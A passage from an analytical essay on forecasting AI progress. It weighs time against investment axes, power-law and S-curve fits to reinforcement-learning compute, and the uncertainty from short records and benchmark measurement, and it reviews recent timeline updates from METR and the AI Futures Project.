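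One commenter thought this slightly wrong. They agreed that the trend would break if investment stopped or if AI sped up research enormously, but between those extremes they expected a straight line over time to predict better. Their evidence was an informal chart of semiconductor history, in which Moore's law fitted poorly when plotted against the log of the industry's current revenue and investment.

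After some replies, the commenter tried cumulative investment, and the fit was notably better, though time in years still fit slightly better. Delaying investment by three years made no important difference. The data ended in 2010, and the commenter expected cumulative investment to fit better than time if the data ran later, but only because companies cut their investment growth as Moore's law faded.

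One defender of the input axis asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't bend the trend if a large one would break it. Another cited Nagy and colleagues' hindcasts, in which Wright's law narrowly performed best, and preferred to rely on that larger sample in a new domain. A third objected to the comparison with chips, arguing that chips have a production learning curve, while task length depends on the scale of the input, as in a scaling law.

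The commenter replied that progress may depend on steps that must happen in sequence, and that feedbacks that speed up a trend and obstacles that slow it roughly cancel unless they are very large. That could be true, and it would explain why forecasts that extrapolate trends over calendar time often do well.

The semiconductor chart is weak evidence for it, though. Smoother axes fitted better, which would happen if chips improved steadily for any reason. Sahal's identity implies that a steady record can't show whether time or investment was responsible. The chart also shows fit to past data, not forecast accuracy.

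Unlike with solar modules, AI developers can change compute while holding the algorithm and the date fixed. Those experiments show that more compute raises capability, so the passage of time can't explain all of the progress. It is unclear how much of the remaining progress would continue during a slowdown. The table shows the pace of progress under three answers, as a share of the past pace. The middle column uses the estimates of Ho and colleagues, and the last column uses the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues.

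| Growth of log compute | Time alone drives progress | Compute plus a fixed yearly gain | Compute drives everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the past | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half the past rate | 100% | 77% | 50% |
| No growth | 100% | 54% | 0% |

With a seven-month doubling time, five years of compute growth at half the past rate would lengthen the horizon about 380-fold in the first column, 100-fold in the second and 20-fold in the third. If compute keeps growing as before, all three columns give the same forecast. The choice of axis therefore matters little for a forecast to 2028 but a lot for one to 2035, unless AI systems start to speed up research, which none of the columns includes.

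### A power law and a false ceiling

Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and the developer rewards correct answers. They trained one model this way for 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) and measured the share of held-out mathematics problems it solved.

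The usual curve for the earlier stage of training is a power law that approaches a ceiling:

R = A − D/G^B

R is the share solved, G the GPU-hours so far, A the ceiling, and B and D are constants. Khatri and colleagues compared it with an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Gmid/G)^B)

where R0 is the starting score and Gmid the point at which half the total gain has arrived.

| Data used for the fit (GPU-hours) | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the S-curve |
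|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

Performance levelled off near 0.65. The power law fitted to the longer range predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, and dropping the first 3,500 hours lowered the predicted ceiling by a quarter. The power law predicted the correct ceiling only when it was fitted to late data alone, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, and by then there was little left to forecast.

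The two curves converge at high compute, where the S-curve reduces to a power law with D = (A − R0) · Gmid^B. They differ in the middle of the climb, where most of the data lie. A power law has no slow start, so it can match the early points only by bending too gently later on.

The 0.65 ceiling applies to one model and one recipe, so it doesn't show that AI progress in general follows an S-curve with a low ceiling. In another of the paper's comparisons, raising the numerical precision of one calculation lifted the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. An industry's curve covers many recipes, and each improvement can start a new rise.

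### Short records and changing tests

If shocks are permanent, the estimated yearly trend is the total change divided by the number of years, so it depends on the first and last points. Models in between help to estimate the residual spread but hardly improve the trend estimate. Published AI trends often contain dozens of models, but that does not make them better supported than a 40-year record of solar prices with one point a year.

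For steady growth, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data is σ²·[τ + τ²/m], where σ² is the variance of the yearly noise. A record from 2019 to late 2026 covers about 7.5 years, so the bracketed sum for a five-year forecast is 5 + 3.3. Ho and colleagues found a possible break in April 2024, when yearly capability growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69. A forecaster who uses only the data since then has 2.6 years of it, and the sum becomes 5 + 9.6. The forecast interval is then about a third wider on the log scale, and two-thirds of the variance comes from error in estimating the trend.

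Keeping the old data is risky too, because it could make the forecast much too low if the acceleration is real. Over three years, the growth rate since the break gives a task length nearly five times as long as the rate of 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues used for their forecast. Their test for breaks can't settle which data to use, because it detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

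Progress may have accelerated further. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for the AI company Anthropic and gives AI assistance as a probable cause, but with no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings. An outside forecaster therefore has to fit the new slope to about a year of data, without the information that could explain it.

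Benchmarks add measurement error. On a benchmark with α = 1, an error of one percentage point in the score shifts the estimated capability by 0.04 if the model scores 50%, but by about 0.21, or more than four months of progress, if it scores 95%. Estimates are also sensitive to small errors when scores are close to zero, as they are on new and very hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks because few models do well on them yet.

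Task length has no upper limit in principle, but testers need long tasks to measure it. The longest task in METR's set took about 16 hours, according to a commenter on the AI Futures forecast, while a one-month horizon is more than 160 hours of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

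The result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times the horizon on METR's set. Its author had expected a factor of 4. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is shorter than METR's by a factor of 2 or 3. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap. At 80% reliability, task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's.

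A constant gap between two sets of tasks would move the line up or down without changing its slope, and a 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the slope wrong too. The residual spread estimated from a single set of tasks does not include this source of error.

The AI Futures Project has changed its method partly for these reasons. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* supplemented task length with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. That revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on a capability index that the group treats as linear in log effective compute.

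The group's simplest model of uplift assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially until programmers are no longer needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, assumes an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. (Uplift − 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But estimates of today's uplift range from 1.04, in a METR study whose figures METR considers too low, to 4, in a survey of Anthropic's staff. With the same doubling time and target, the lower estimate gives 44 months and the higher gives 13.

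Kokotajlo found it reassuring that task length, revenue and uplift gave him nearly the same date. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the inputs were independent, but he had guessed many of them himself, and according to the update, existing views may have influenced the guesses.

The forecasts have also moved quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. By November 2026, the project expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, to happen in 2027.
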